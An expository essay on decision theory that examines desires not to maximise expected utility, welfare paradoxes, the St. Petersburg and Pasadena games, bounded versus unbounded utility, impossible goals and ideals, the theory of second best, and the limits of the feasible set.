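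One defence of consistency doesn't involve the dean. Imagine that she is only deciding what to eat, and prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She settles on mushroom, switches to pineapple, then to onion, and then back to mushroom. Each round takes time and gets her no closer to dinner. She would do better to treat the three as equal, pick one, and use the time to look for something she likes more than all of them. Cyclic preferences can therefore waste time in everyday decisions, though usually not much, since most people get hungry and stop switching.

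It also matters whether the person values the round trip itself. Someone might enjoy a large meal so much that she would gladly pay to be hungry again and eat another. An observer who recorded only "hungry" and "full" would see her pay to end up where she started, although by her own account she had paid for a second dinner.

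## Checking that every option has an expected utility

A person can rank every outcome without cycles or gaps and still be unable to calculate the expected utility of her options. Sometimes the value of an outcome depends on whether she reached it by maximising expected utility, which makes the calculation circular. In other cases the possible gains grow so fast that they have no finite average.

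### A desire not to maximise

A person whose only basic desire is to avoid maximising expected utility can never get what she wants, because all her options tie and so each of them maximises it. Schwarz also considers someone who has this desire but likes apples too. When she must choose between an apple and a banana, her options don't tie.

Suppose the apple is worth 1 to her and the banana 0, with a penalty of 2 if the option she takes maximises expected utility, meaning that no other option has a higher expected utility. From best to worst, she ranks the complete outcomes as an apple without the penalty (1), a banana without it (0), an apple with it (−1) and a banana with it (−2). She knows which fruit she will get and what she desires, so the expected utility of each option should be the utility of the outcome it leads to. We still need to find out which options carry the penalty.

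| Supposition | Apple | Banana | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the apple maximises | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 | The banana has more |
| Only the banana maximises | 1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | The apple has more |
| Both maximise | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 − 2 = −2 | The apple has more |

All three suppositions contradict themselves. Schwarz concludes that at least one of her options can't have a well-defined expected utility.

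With a penalty of 0.5, the first supposition is consistent. The apple is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is still more than the banana's 0, so she takes the apple despite the penalty. More generally, let g be the difference in value between the two fruits and p the penalty. If only the apple maximises, its lead shrinks from g to g − p, so this supposition is consistent exactly when p is smaller than g. The other two are never consistent, because penalising only the banana can't make it worth more than the apple, and penalising both fruits equally can't make them tie. So two unequal options have expected utilities if and only if the penalty is smaller than the difference between them.

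Schwarz suspects that the desire not to maximise can cause trouble without being stronger than her other desires. In the choice between these two fruits, it causes trouble only if it is at least as strong as they are. But if her penalty is 0.5 and someone offers her a pear worth 0.8, the apple leads by only 0.2 and the contradiction returns. However small the penalty, it will exceed the difference between some pair of options, provided she can tell options apart finely enough.

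He also suspects that she needn't be certain of her own desires. Suppose the penalty is again 2, and she is 70% confident that only the apple maximises and 30% confident that only the banana does. The apple's expected utility is 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4 and the banana's is 0 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.6, so the apple does maximise, as she thought. If she is 80% confident, the figures are −0.6 for the apple and −0.4 for the banana, so the banana maximises and she is wrong. She can be right only if her confidence is below 75%, so her options have expected utilities as long as she isn't too sure which one maximises.

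### A bonus for irrationality

If we accept Schwarz's conclusion that her options have no expected utilities, we return to the first row of the table. An option without an expected utility can't have the highest one, so neither option carries the penalty. The apple is then worth 1 and the banana 0, which makes the apple the option that maximises expected utility.

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, found the same loop in a puzzle about a man with ordinary desires. Adam can take one box containing $10, or two boxes containing $10 each. A completely trustworthy Mr. Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking both boxes looks rational, so Adam thinks of taking one to earn the bonus. But if taking one would bring him $110, it is rational, and he forfeits the bonus. Taking both boxes as the "irrational" choice fails in the same way, so whichever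 option he takes, he will wish he had taken the other.

Koons (1992), in the introduction to *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, gives a version with an empty box, a box containing $100 and a bonus of $1,000. Taking the empty box is irrational if and only if it isn't, just as the liar sentence "I am not true" is true if and only if it isn't. In both Koons's puzzle and Adam's, the bonus is larger than the difference between the options, as we would expect from the condition on the penalty. If Mr. Z. offered only $5, one box would bring at most $15, and Adam could simply take two.

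Adam might decide that there is no fact about which of his choices is rational, ignore the promise, and take both boxes for $20. But then taking one box would be irrational after all, and would earn the bonus. Gaifman replies that the promise doesn't give Adam a condition he can use in deciding. Adam may conclude that one box is worse than two, but he isn't entitled to infer from this that taking one would earn him $100. An onlooker can make that inference. If Adam takes one box on a whim, believing it is the worse choice, he has earned the bonus and will probably be surprised to get it. Gaifman compares this to the remark "There is a finch in the garden, but Moore doesn't believe it," which anyone except Moore can make without absurdity.

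Striking out a condition just because it causes trouble may look arbitrary, so Gaifman adds a case in which it causes none. Mr. Z. now promises $100 for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it. Suppose he had to pay someone $11 to open the second box. Gaifman says that Adam shouldn't pay, since the box holds only $10, and that he would forfeit the bonus if he did. But one could as easily suppose, without contradiction, that paying is rational because it earns the bonus. Adam can't use the promise to find an answer, because it supports whichever one he starts from. This is a better reason to leave the condition out than the trouble it causes elsewhere.

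In the fruit case, Gaifman's reply implies that she should take the apple, which is sensible advice. But to follow it she must ignore something she wants for its own sake, and wants more than the apple, whereas Adam only has to ignore a promise he can't use. The advice therefore isn't based on her whole utility function, and someone who thinks that no basic desire is unreasonable can't tell her that this desire doesn't count.

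### Wanting one's life to go badly

Philosophers of welfare have been arguing about a closely related problem. On a desire theory of welfare, a life goes better when the person gets what they want and worse when they don't, in proportion to how much they want it. In *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, Bradley (2007) imagines Epimenides, who has two desires. He wants an apple, with intensity 5, and doesn't get one. He also wants his life to go badly, with intensity 10. If his life goes badly, he gets this second wish, and his life has a value of −5 + 10 = 5, which means it goes well. If his life doesn't go badly, he doesn't get the wish, and his life has a value of −5 − 10 = −15, which means it does go badly.

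Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, applies the idea to a single moment. Someone's desires for a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather leave them with a well-being of −6, and they also want, with intensity 10, to be badly off. If that last desire is satisfied, their total is 4, so they are not badly off and the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, their total is −16, so they are badly off and the desire is satisfied.

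As with the fruit, whether there is a contradiction depends on the numbers. Skow describes a person eating peanuts who wants the peanuts with intensity 20 and wants to be badly off with intensity 10. Their welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, so they are not badly off and there is no contradiction. As they eat, the desire for peanuts weakens, and once its intensity falls below 10 the case becomes inconsistent. In general, if the other desires contribute b and the desire to be badly off has intensity d, the contradiction arises whenever b is at least −d and less than d, so it does not arise for lives that are going very well or very badly.

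These paradoxes depend on a theory of welfare. A hedonist, who thinks that welfare is just pleasure and the absence of pain, can describe Epimenides without difficulty. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends the desire theory by restating the paradox without the word "welfare". Suppose someone wants, with intensity 10, to have more frustrated desire than satisfied desire, and already has 6 units of frustration. The same contradiction follows whatever welfare is, so he argues that it is a problem for everyone. Bradley replies that the desire theory still has a problem of its own, because wanting one's life to go badly seems possible and becomes paradoxical only if the desire theory is true.

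Schwarz's example involves a theory of choice, though not a theory of welfare. If the person with the fruit chose by whim, she could easily avoid maximising anything. The contradiction arises only if we assume that every option has an expected utility that reflects all her desires, including her desire not to maximise.

### Can anyone have such a desire?

The simplest reply is that nobody can want to be badly off. Skow sets out the best case for this. On one account, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways one believes would bring it about. A desire therefore divides the ways the world might be into wanted and unwanted. If no consistent division exists, there is no desire, whatever the person says or believes. Someone who keeps trying to be badly off may really want something else, such as to have none of their ordinary desires satisfied.

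It is awkward to say that the desire to be badly off is impossible only when it leads to a contradiction. The peanut eater would then lose this desire the moment the appetite for peanuts drops below 10, but would notice only a waning appetite. Schwarz's person would similarly lose her desire not to maximise when someone brings out a pear, and regain it when they take the pear away. To avoid this, we would have to say that nobody ever has such desires, even in choices where they lead to no contradiction.

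A general ban would also have to cover innocent-looking desires. Skow imagines two people, A and B, who each have one desire, neither of which is about their own welfare. A wants B to be well off, and B wants A to be badly off. On the desire theory, A is well off exactly when B is, and B is well off exactly when A isn't, so their desires can't exist together. Bradley gets the same result with one person who lives for two days. On Tuesday the person wants Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday they want Tuesday to have gone well.

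Bradley also rejects a rule that desires about desires don't count towards welfare. A smoker may want to lose her desire to smoke, and it would be odd if losing it didn't make her better off. He is nearly as doubtful of a rule that only worthy desires count. A man who has done terrible things may, out of a sense of justice, want his life to go badly, and we might think better of him for it.

Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, argues that a milder rule, which excludes only incoherent attitudes, is not enough for theories that measure welfare by what people judge to be good for them. Such theories can dismiss the case of Epimenides, because it makes no sense to judge that something is good for you because it is bad for you. But Davies also describes Pythagoras, who dislikes the number ten. Nine of his judgements about what is good for him have come true. His remaining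 judgement is that it would be good for him if fewer than ten did. If this one comes true, it is the tenth, and so it doesn't. If it doesn't, only nine have, and so it does. The judgement itself is coherent, since it would have come true without contradiction if only eight others had. Davies compares Pythagoras to a customer who wants two cakes but can afford only one, and who is unlucky rather than confused about what he values.

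Skow prefers to allow the desire and change the arithmetic. He lets satisfaction come in degrees, from 1 for complete satisfaction to −1 for complete frustration. Suppose welfare at a moment can range from −20 to 20, and the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −W/20 when welfare is W. The person at −6 then has

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/20)

which gives W = −4. They are badly off, and their wish to be so is satisfied to degree 0.2. The contradiction arose because welfare had to jump from one side of zero to the other. If satisfaction varies smoothly, there is always a point at which the two sides of the equation agree.

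The same method gives the apple and the banana expected utilities if the penalty for an option rises in a straight line from 0, when its expected utility is 2 below its rival's, to 2, when it is 2 above. The apple then has an expected utility of −0.25 and the banana −0.75, so she should take the apple. But this changes her desire. She originally disliked taking the option with the highest expected utility, however small its lead, and now her dislike depends on how far the option's expected utility is above or below its rival's. Skow admits that his solution does not allow for desires with a sharp cut-off, and doubts that people can tell by reflection that theirs have one. His doubt is plausible for a vague wish to be badly off, but less so for someone who has learnt what maximising means and dislikes exactly that.

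Accepting some undefined values therefore seems better than forbidding the desire. The problem then arises only in choices where the penalty is at least as large as the best option's lead, and nobody's desires have to change with what is in the fruit bowl. But this approach requires Gaifman's restriction, under which an agent who accepts that her options have no expected utility must not conclude from this that she has escaped the penalty.

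### The St. Petersburg game

An option can also lack a usable expected utility when all the desires involved are ordinary. The St. Petersburg game, whose prize starts at $2 and doubles with each extra toss, has an expected prize of

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play the St. Petersburg game, despite a 3/4 chance of winning no more than $4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised a dice version of the problem in 1713. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér suggested that sensible people value money by its use to them, which might grow only as fast as the square root of the amount. The game's expected utility is then 0.71 + 0.5 + 0.35 + … = 2.41, the same as the utility of a certain $5.83.

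This solves the problem only for these particular prizes. As Karl Menger pointed out in 1934, larger prizes can make up for the declining value of each extra dollar. If the prizes are $4, $16, $64 and so on, their square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Only bounded utility functions, which have a ceiling that no outcome exceeds and a floor that none falls below, are safe from this. Suppose the ceiling is 100 and the prizes have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64, with every later prize at 100. The first six possible lengths of the game still add 1 each, but all the longer ones together add only 100 × 1/64, so the game's expected utility is about 7.56.

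Without a ceiling, the game is better than every prize it can pay, since each prize is finite. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, think the real problem for people with such preferences is that they can't value the game the same as any possible outcome, rather than infinity as such. An outcome better than every finite prize would be too good to match the game, because the game is certain to pay a finite prize.

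Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game, arguing that anyone who offers it is lying about the size of their bank. But even a small chance that the offer is honest gives it infinite expected utility, because any positive probability multiplied by an infinite value is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson with the point that the paradox is contagious, since every option with any chance of leading to the game also has infinite expected utility. If going to the shops and staying in bed both have such a chance, expected utility can't distinguish between them.

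Expected utility also can't distinguish the St. Petersburg game from a better one. Every prize in Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game is one unit higher, yet both games have infinite expected utility. Colyvan proposes averaging the differences between two options instead of comparing their averages. The difference here is one unit for every outcome, so the Petrograd game ranks higher. This method fails if each game offers a further St. Petersburg game as one of its prizes but with different probabilities, because calculating the difference then requires subtracting infinity from infinity.

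In the Pasadena game, the expected utility is not even infinite. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss n. If n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility, and if n is even, the player loses that amount. In the order of the tosses, the terms are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

and their sum is about 0.69. If we take two losses after each gain instead, the sum begins 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 and comes to about 0.35. Other orders give any total one likes. The prizes and their probabilities are the same each time, and nothing about the game makes one order the right one.

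### A gamble that is better than itself

It might seem that the averages are to blame, and that someone with unbounded values could do without them and just compare gambles directly. A short proof shows that this doesn't help. It uses three assumptions about a person's preferences:

- Antisymmetry: she never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a starting outcome Z and an endless list of prizes P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. She prefers an even chance of Z or P₁ to having Z for certain. She also prefers an even chance of Z or the next prize on the list to having any given prize for certain.
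- Dominance: if she improves what a gamble gives on every branch and leaves the probabilities of the branches alone, she prefers the new gamble. This holds even if there are infinitely many branches.

If Z has utility 0, prizes with utilities 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on would meet the second assumption, since each utility is more than twice the one before. The proof doesn't use utilities or assume that her preferences are complete or transitive.

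1. Let G be a gamble with a 1/2 chance of Z, a 1/4 chance of P₁, a 1/8 chance of P₂, a 1/16 chance of P₃ and so on.
2. On the branch where G gives Z, give her an even chance of Z or P₁ instead. She prefers this.
3. Where G gives P₁, give her an even chance of Z or P₂. Where it gives P₂, give her an even chance of Z or P₃, and continue in this way down the list. She prefers each of these replacements as well.
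4. Call the new gamble H. It improves on G on every branch, so by dominance she prefers H to G.
5. Now work out the chances in H. Every branch gives Z half the time, so the chance of Z is 1/2. P₁ comes only from the branch that used to give Z, so its chance is half of 1/2, or 1/4. P₂ comes only from the branch that used to give P₁, so its chance is half of 1/4, or 1/8. The chance of P₃ is 1/16, and so on.
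6. These are exactly the chances in G, so H and G are the same gamble, and she prefers G to itself.
7. Antisymmetry rules this out, since A and B can both be G.

The proof rearranges an infinite sum, but this doesn't change the result because the terms are probabilities, which are never negative and total 1. One reader objected to this step because rearranging an infinite sum that has no limit can produce nonsense. That objection would be fair if the proof added up utilities, as in the Pasadena game.

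If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, even a weaker form of dominance leads to a contradiction. It requires only that a mixture of gambles that are all worse than some fixed outcome is itself worse than that outcome, and that a mixture of gambles that are all better is itself better. Suppose a gamble has outcomes with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the first pair contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, the next contributes 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is also negative. The gamble is then a mixture of things worse than a certain 0, so it is worse than 0. If we instead leave the first outcome by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first outcome contributes 1/2, the first pair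 contributes −3/4 + 9/8 = 3/8, and every later pair is also positive. The same gamble is therefore also better than 0.

### What to give up

Someone who rejects unbounded utilities avoids these problems, because a bounded function gives every gamble a finite expected utility. Switching to one needn't change her ranking of outcomes. If her utilities start at 0 and have no upper limit, she can replace each number u with u/(u + 100), which keeps the order and never reaches 1. But this changes her attitude to risk. Suppose she can keep an outcome worth 900 or take a gamble with a 90% chance of 9,900 and a 10% chance of nothing. On the old scale, the gamble is worth 8,910, almost ten times as much as keeping 900. On the new scale, 900 becomes 0.9 and 9,900 becomes 0.99, so the gamble is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 and she would rather keep what she has.

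The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms imply that utility is bounded, because continuity fails if a prize has infinite value. This rules out infinitely valuable prizes, but not an endless series of prizes whose utilities are finite and grow without limit, unless the agent must also rank gambles like the St. Petersburg game. If each gamble has only finitely many possible outcomes, the agent's preferences can satisfy all four axioms even though utility is unbounded.

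Introspection gives a more direct argument for a bound. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay defending bounded utility, describes its author trying to imagine a perfect world. If the author's values had no limit, there should always have been another large improvement to make, but the improvements became smaller and smaller. The essay also cites Vann McGee's proof that an agent with unbounded utility can be certain to lose by accepting an infinite series of bets, each favourable by itself. McGee granted that mortals never get to place infinitely many bets.

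One reader of the essay asked where the bound would be. If it is low enough to matter in practice, the agent will stop caring about very large numbers of lives, which many people consider a moral failing. If it is astronomically high, the function is in practice unbounded. The same reader pictured someone approaching the limit, caring less and less about each new thing and ending up in a torpor. The reader also compared McGee's result to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to equal plus or minus infinity depending on how one groups the terms. Mathematicians conclude from this that some series have no sum, not that there is a largest integer.

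Someone who accepts that lesson may keep unbounded utilities and give up dominance for gambles with infinitely many outcomes. She can say that two gambles of infinite value are not comparable. This is somewhat reasonable, since a rule that works in finite cases doesn't always carry over to infinite ones. But she then has no preference for the Petrograd game over the St. Petersburg game, or for an extra dollar in every possible future if her prospects are already infinitely good. Russell and Isaacs show that people with such preferences also pay to avoid information. Suppose she holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game that someone has already played, and she doesn't know the result. Whatever the result, she has won only a finite amount, so once she learns it she will gladly pay $100 to exchange her winnings for a new ticket. Before she learns it, the new ticket minus $100 is clearly worse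 than the ticket she holds. She would therefore pay someone not to tell her how much she has won.

She can also keep both unbounded utilities and dominance by admitting only gambles with finite expected utility. In a reply to *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, one reader supposed that each planet in the universe is worth 1, and that the probability of there being exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. The number of planets has no upper limit, so neither does utility, but the expected utility is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2. Another online essay, *Utility need not be bounded*, changes Leonard Savage's axioms to allow acts and outcomes of unbounded utility, and still derives probability and utility from preferences by his method.

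This third course depends on her beliefs as well as her desires, because probabilities must fall faster than utilities rise. It is doubtful that reasonable beliefs always meet this condition. A few words can describe a staggeringly large number of happy people, so anyone who gives simple hypotheses a fair chance will give the hypothesis that these people exist far too much probability for its size. She could assign lower probabilities to hypotheses with larger payoffs, but critics find it strange to build such a penalty into beliefs about how large the universe is. And if she allows even a small chance that someone could run a real St. Petersburg game with prizes in utility, the expected utility becomes infinite again.

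A more radical proposal is to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty in such cases, but nobody has yet worked out what would replace them. Of the available approaches, admitting only gambles with finite expectation fits best with what people seem to mean when they say that more is always better, and most everyday choices involve only such gambles. But only a bounded utility function guarantees that every option has an expected utility, whatever the agent comes to believe.

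### Can someone be wrong about having an unbounded utility function?

Someone who says she values every extra life equally, however many there already are, may feel that none of this is a reason to change her utility function. She may say that it is not open to revision. In 2011 a contributor to an online forum on rationality tested such people with an offer that the contributor admitted was false.

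The challenger asked readers to send a dollar, though nobody had done so by June of that year. In return, the challenger, if a god, would toss a coin until it landed heads and, after N tails, create a universe that improved on the present one by at least 2ᴺ times the utility of a dollar. The chance of exactly N tails is 1/2ᴺ⁺¹, so each possible N adds at least half the utility of a dollar, and the total is infinite. It remains infinite after multiplying by the tiny probability that the challenger is a god. So anyone with an unbounded utility function should keep sending dollars until they have none left.

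The test is weaker than it looks, because the empty inbox is compatible with unbounded utility. Someone who keeps the dollar might still change her mind tomorrow and send it, so keeping it also has infinite expected utility, and maximising expected utility gives her no reason to prefer sending it. Another reader suggested putting the probability that the challenger can grant 2ᴺ units of utility at 1/4ᴺ. The product is 1/2ᴺ, so the total is finite and she keeps the dollar. This means giving zero probability to a god with unlimited power, which the reader was happy to do.

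The challenger made a better argument in the discussion that followed. People may be entitled to their utility functions, but they can't find out what those are by introspection alone. Whether a utility function approximately describes how a person acts is a question of fact. The challenger claimed that nobody does or could act as an unbounded function requires, so a person who says she has one is mistaken. If she says she wants to have one, she wants something impossible because she wrongly believes it is possible. The kindest thing a helper could do is give her what she would want if she had true beliefs.

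A defender of unbounded utility replied that the challenger had refuted only the most obvious way of using such a function, and that some of the axioms are questionable anyway, so it isn't very surprising that they fail in extreme cases. The defender wanted to describe their own preferences accurately, thought it likely that these grew in proportion to the number of people, and didn't think this should be ruled out just because current theory couldn't handle it. The challenger answered that a utility function can't be used to predict anything without a rule for turning it into choices, and asked whether any rule gave reasonable results for an unbounded one. The defender admitted that none did if probabilities favour hypotheses that a short computer program can describe, and conceded that a utility function alone doesn't fully describe someone's preferences.

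Each side is right on one reading of utility. If a utility function only summarises how someone ranks gambles, she can't have the function without the ranking. The proof shows that no ranking can combine unbounded utilities with dominance over every possible gamble, so anyone who claims to have such a ranking is mistaken, even if she is sincere. If utility instead measures the strength of desires, the defender's claim may well be true, because someone can care about the ten-billionth person as much as the first, and no theorem about gambles shows otherwise.

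The same distinction helps with the charge of wanting the impossible. She can coherently want more happy people always to be better, without limit. But the proof rules out combining this with a rule that compares all gambles and respects dominance. If she wants both, the challenger is right that we should ask what she would want with true beliefs. She might settle for a bound, or for a rule that covers only gambles with finite expectation. The challenger assumed that a well-informed person would choose the bound, but nothing in the exchange shows that she would.

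## Checking that the goal can be reached and a best option exists

A bounded utility function gives every option an expected utility, but the outcome it ranks highest may be impossible to achieve. Suppose a woman of sixty would most like to be twenty again. She assigns that a utility of 100, getting fit 10 and staying as she is 4. Her preferences are still consistent, because the axioms concern what she prefers, not what she can do. She chooses only among the options in her feasible set, so she decides to get fit. She would make the same decision if being twenty again had a utility of 1,000 or 0.

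### Why the goal is out of reach

Some goals are logically impossible to achieve. Hubin (1991) mentions in *Irrational Desires* the desire to prove a theorem that, unknown to anyone, can't be proved. Suppose a mathematician values the proof at 50, thinks she has a 20% chance of finding it, and could instead spend the year on a project worth 8. Trying has an expected utility of 10, so given her beliefs she should try.

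Hubin contrasts this with the way we advise other people, which is to take their desires as they are but correct their beliefs. If a friend wants to make money and thinks shares in Megamotors are a good investment, but you know the price is about to crash, you don't tell her to buy them. Judged in this way, the mathematician has no reason to try, since nothing she could do is a means to the proof. Once she learns there is no proof, she has no reason to try on either way of judging. She may still wish for one, but Jeffrey's rule can't give the wish a utility, because it averages over the ways a proposition could come true and she now knows there are none.

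The laws of nature rule out a perpetual-motion machine, but people can describe a world that contains one and say how much they would like to live in it. So someone's intrinsic utility function can include the machine. Suppose an inventor values it at a million and puts the chance that physicists are wrong and he succeeds at one in a billion. Working on it then adds 0.001 to the expected utility of his day, less than almost any other use of the day would add. If he valued the machine highly enough, working on it would be his best option despite the tiny chance of success, which is one of the problems with unbounded utilities.

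Someone who wants a house but can't afford one today lacks only the money. She can start saving, and her wish for a house makes saving more valuable to her now. To find out whether she can reach the goal, she has to consider long series of actions as well as what she can do immediately.

### Is it irrational to pursue an impossible goal?

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that it is irrational to pursue a goal that can't be reached. He wanted to avoid relativism about science. He understood scientific methods as advice of the form "if you want A, do X", so if every aim were as good as any other, people could justify any method they liked. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, gives the example of a creationist who makes agreement with a literal reading of the Torah the main aim of science. Laudan therefore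 needed grounds for rejecting some aims. One was that an aim should help people choose means, which he thought "utopian" aims can't do.

Laudan called an aim demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out, semantically utopian if its supporters can't say clearly what it is, and epistemically utopian if they have no way to tell whether they have reached it. He thought that simplicity and elegance are often semantically utopian and that truth is epistemically utopian, which would make it irrational for scientists to seek the truth. Cíntora answers that scientists do have tests, though fallible ones, for when a theory is false.

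Cíntora's main objection is that Laudan treats two kinds of impossible goal as one. In one passage Laudan condemns goals that no action would promote, and in another he condemns goals that nobody can achieve. Perfect social justice may be impossible to achieve, but people can promote it. Cíntora is willing to call a goal irrational if nobody can even get closer to it. He calls an unachievable goal an ideal if people can approach it without any known limit, and he thinks it can be rational to pursue. Rejecting an ideal because it can't be fully achieved would be like a tantrum in which someone demands everything they want and otherwise claims not to care.

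Whether an unreachable goal can guide choice depends on the utilities given to outcomes that fall short of it. Suppose a reformer gives perfect justice a utility of 100 and everything short of it 0. All her feasible options then tie at 0, and Laudan is right that her goal can't help her choose. But if she gives the present state of society 20 and a less unjust one 60, her goal can guide her towards the less unjust society, even though she will never reach 100.

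Cíntora thinks people have to aim at the ideal itself, because they don't know how much of something like self-knowledge would be enough, and because any lesser target would lose its appeal. But someone who prefers more self-knowledge to less doesn't need to decide how much is enough.

He also argues that people admire idealists such as Socrates and St Francis, so a theory on which they are irrational must be too strict. This argument is weaker, because we can admire someone's courage without thinking that they chose their goal well. Another of his examples is the Soviet dissidents of the 1950s, whom psychiatrists considered insane for pursuing a political freedom that seemed hopeless. But logic and physics didn't rule out that freedom. The dissidents only lacked the means to achieve it. The psychiatrists were too sure that it was impossible, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer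 existed.

Agassi (1981), in *On pursuing the unattainable*, takes a position between Laudan's and a blanket defence of idealism. He holds that it can be rational to attempt the impossible, but that some impossible aims are not reasonable to pursue. He gives the unity of science and of mankind as an example of a worthwhile aim, though he thinks it may well be impossible.

In *Can What is Impossible to Achieve be an Ideal for Us?*, Vallicella extends the principle that "ought" implies "can" to ideals. The Stoics wanted to become so calm that nothing outside their control could affect them. Vallicella thinks human beings can't do this, and concludes that it can't be an ideal for them. This is plausible if an ideal is a demand, because it would be unfair to blame a man in agony for not staying calm. But someone can prefer complete calm to partial calm without demanding it of anyone.

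### Acting for what an action stands for

Robert Nozick agreed with Laudan in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He held that a rational person has no desires that she knows are impossible to fulfil, and no goal that she knows she could never reach by any route, however long. But he also had a theory that seems to support idealists.

Decision theorists usually assume that an action gets its value from what it might cause. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick argues that an action can also get value from what it stands for, which he calls symbolic utility. For example, men once fought duels to "maintain honor", at a considerable risk of death. He thinks we can recognise symbolic utility when people keep doing something despite strong evidence that it doesn't have the effect they claim for it. He suggests that some anti-drug measures persist because they symbolise reducing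 drug use.

The theory has to explain why people don't perform symbolic actions all the time. If washing one's hands stands for being free of guilt, and being free of guilt is very valuable, why would anyone stop washing? Nozick answers that these values change. Someone who has just washed has less guilt left to remove, and someone who is hungry may care more about eating.

Cíntora (2008), in *¿Pueden los ideales ser racionales?*, uses Nozick's theory to argue against his ban on impossible goals. A life spent working for perfect justice may symbolise being the kind of person one wants to be, which can give lasting self-respect. So it can be rational to pursue the ideal even though nobody will ever attain it.

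This is a good reason to strive, but it doesn't show that the impossible goal itself is rational, because striving is something a person can do. The argument would also justify too many goals. An inventor might keep building perpetual-motion machines that fail because this symbolises defiance of human limits. Cíntora's argument would make the inventor's project rational too, although he never gets closer to a working machine and Cíntora was ready to call such goals irrational. The better defence of ideals is that people can approach them.

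### Getting as close as possible

When people can't reach an ideal, getting as close to it as they can may be a mistake. In economic theory, an ideal economy meets several conditions at once. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed, in their theory of second best, that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even if it is still possible. Suppose a monopoly pollutes a river and nobody can make it stop. Monopolies keep prices high by producing less, so if the government breaks this one up, output and pollution will both rise.

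The same thing can happen outside economics. Two climbers want to cross a steep slope of ice. Ideally they would tie themselves to one rope and anchor it to the ice, but they left the anchors at home.

| Conditions they meet | What happens if someone slips | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Together, roped and anchored (out of reach) | The anchor holds the fall | 10 |
| Together and roped | Both fall | 3 |
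| Together | One falls and the other gets help | 6 |
| None (one climber crosses alone) | Nobody is there to get help | 4 |

Without anchors, meeting two of the three conditions scores 3 and meeting one scores 6. Anchors make the rope valuable instead of dangerous, so a climber who just counts the conditions met will choose the worst option.

The conditions can also be matters of degree. Schwarz describes the general problem with a function V that assigns a desirability to every combination of features. Suppose two singers would ideally both sing at a loudness of 10, but one has a cold and can't get above 6. Let x be her loudness and y her partner's, and let

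V = 100 − (10 − x)² − (10 − y)² − 3(x − y)²

where the last term is the harm done by poor balance. If her partner sings at the ideal loudness of 10, V is 100 − 16 − 0 − 48 = 36. If he sings at 7, V is 100 − 16 − 9 − 3 = 72, which is the best they can do. If balance didn't matter, the last term would disappear and he should sing at 10 after all. So getting as close as possible is safe when the value of each feature doesn't depend on the others.

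Schwarz asks whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that approaching an ideal is a mistake. The answer depends on how we measure closeness. The climbers want company and safety for their own sake, but not the rope. If we measure closeness by company and safety, crossing together without a rope is closer to their ideal than crossing with one. One could defend the advice to approach an ideal by measuring closeness only in things that people want for their own sake. But if an option offers more company and less safety than another, we need to know how much each matters before we can say which option is closer to the ideal. The utility function already contains those weights, so the climbers might as well use it to compare their options directly.

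Political philosophers similarly debate whether reformers should try to give real institutions the features of perfectly just ones. In *Assessing ideal theories*, David Wiens argues that the theory of second best does not, in general, refute the view that they should. But it does mean that people who hold this view must investigate what effects those features would have in the real world and compare the alternatives, which most of them have not considered part of their job.

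### Where the feasible set ends

The climbers knew exactly what they could do, but the limits of the feasible set are often unclear. In *The Importance of Defining the Feasible Set*, Cowen (2007) argues that feasibility is usually a matter of degree. Nobody takes seriously Charles Fourier's belief that socialism would bring oceans of lemonade, but it is harder to say whether a lake or a swimming pool of lemonade would be feasible. Similarly, citizens could feasibly give another 0.1% of their income to charity, and expecting them all to give 70% is utopian, but no exact percentage marks the limit.

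Economists often treat moving resources around within a fixed budget as feasible, and getting more resources for nothing as utopian. Cowen objects that people already own and control the existing resources, so moving them also has costs. When Milton Friedman proposed ending government support for milk prices, the dairy lobby could have called him a utopian like Fourier because the government hadn't adopted his proposal. Taken to its limit, this objection implies that only the present state of the world is feasible, a consistent view that almost nobody holds.

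Cowen thinks disagreements about feasibility explain some political disputes that seem to be about facts or values. A social democrat and a classical liberal may agree that a large welfare state run by wise and benevolent rulers would be better than a small government, but harder to achieve. If the classical liberal cares more about feasibility, the two will still recommend different policies.

Cowen rejects combining the two considerations by multiplying how good an option is by its probability, because an option can be perfectly feasible but very improbable. For example, a shopper could spend all her wages on turnips, but she almost certainly won't.

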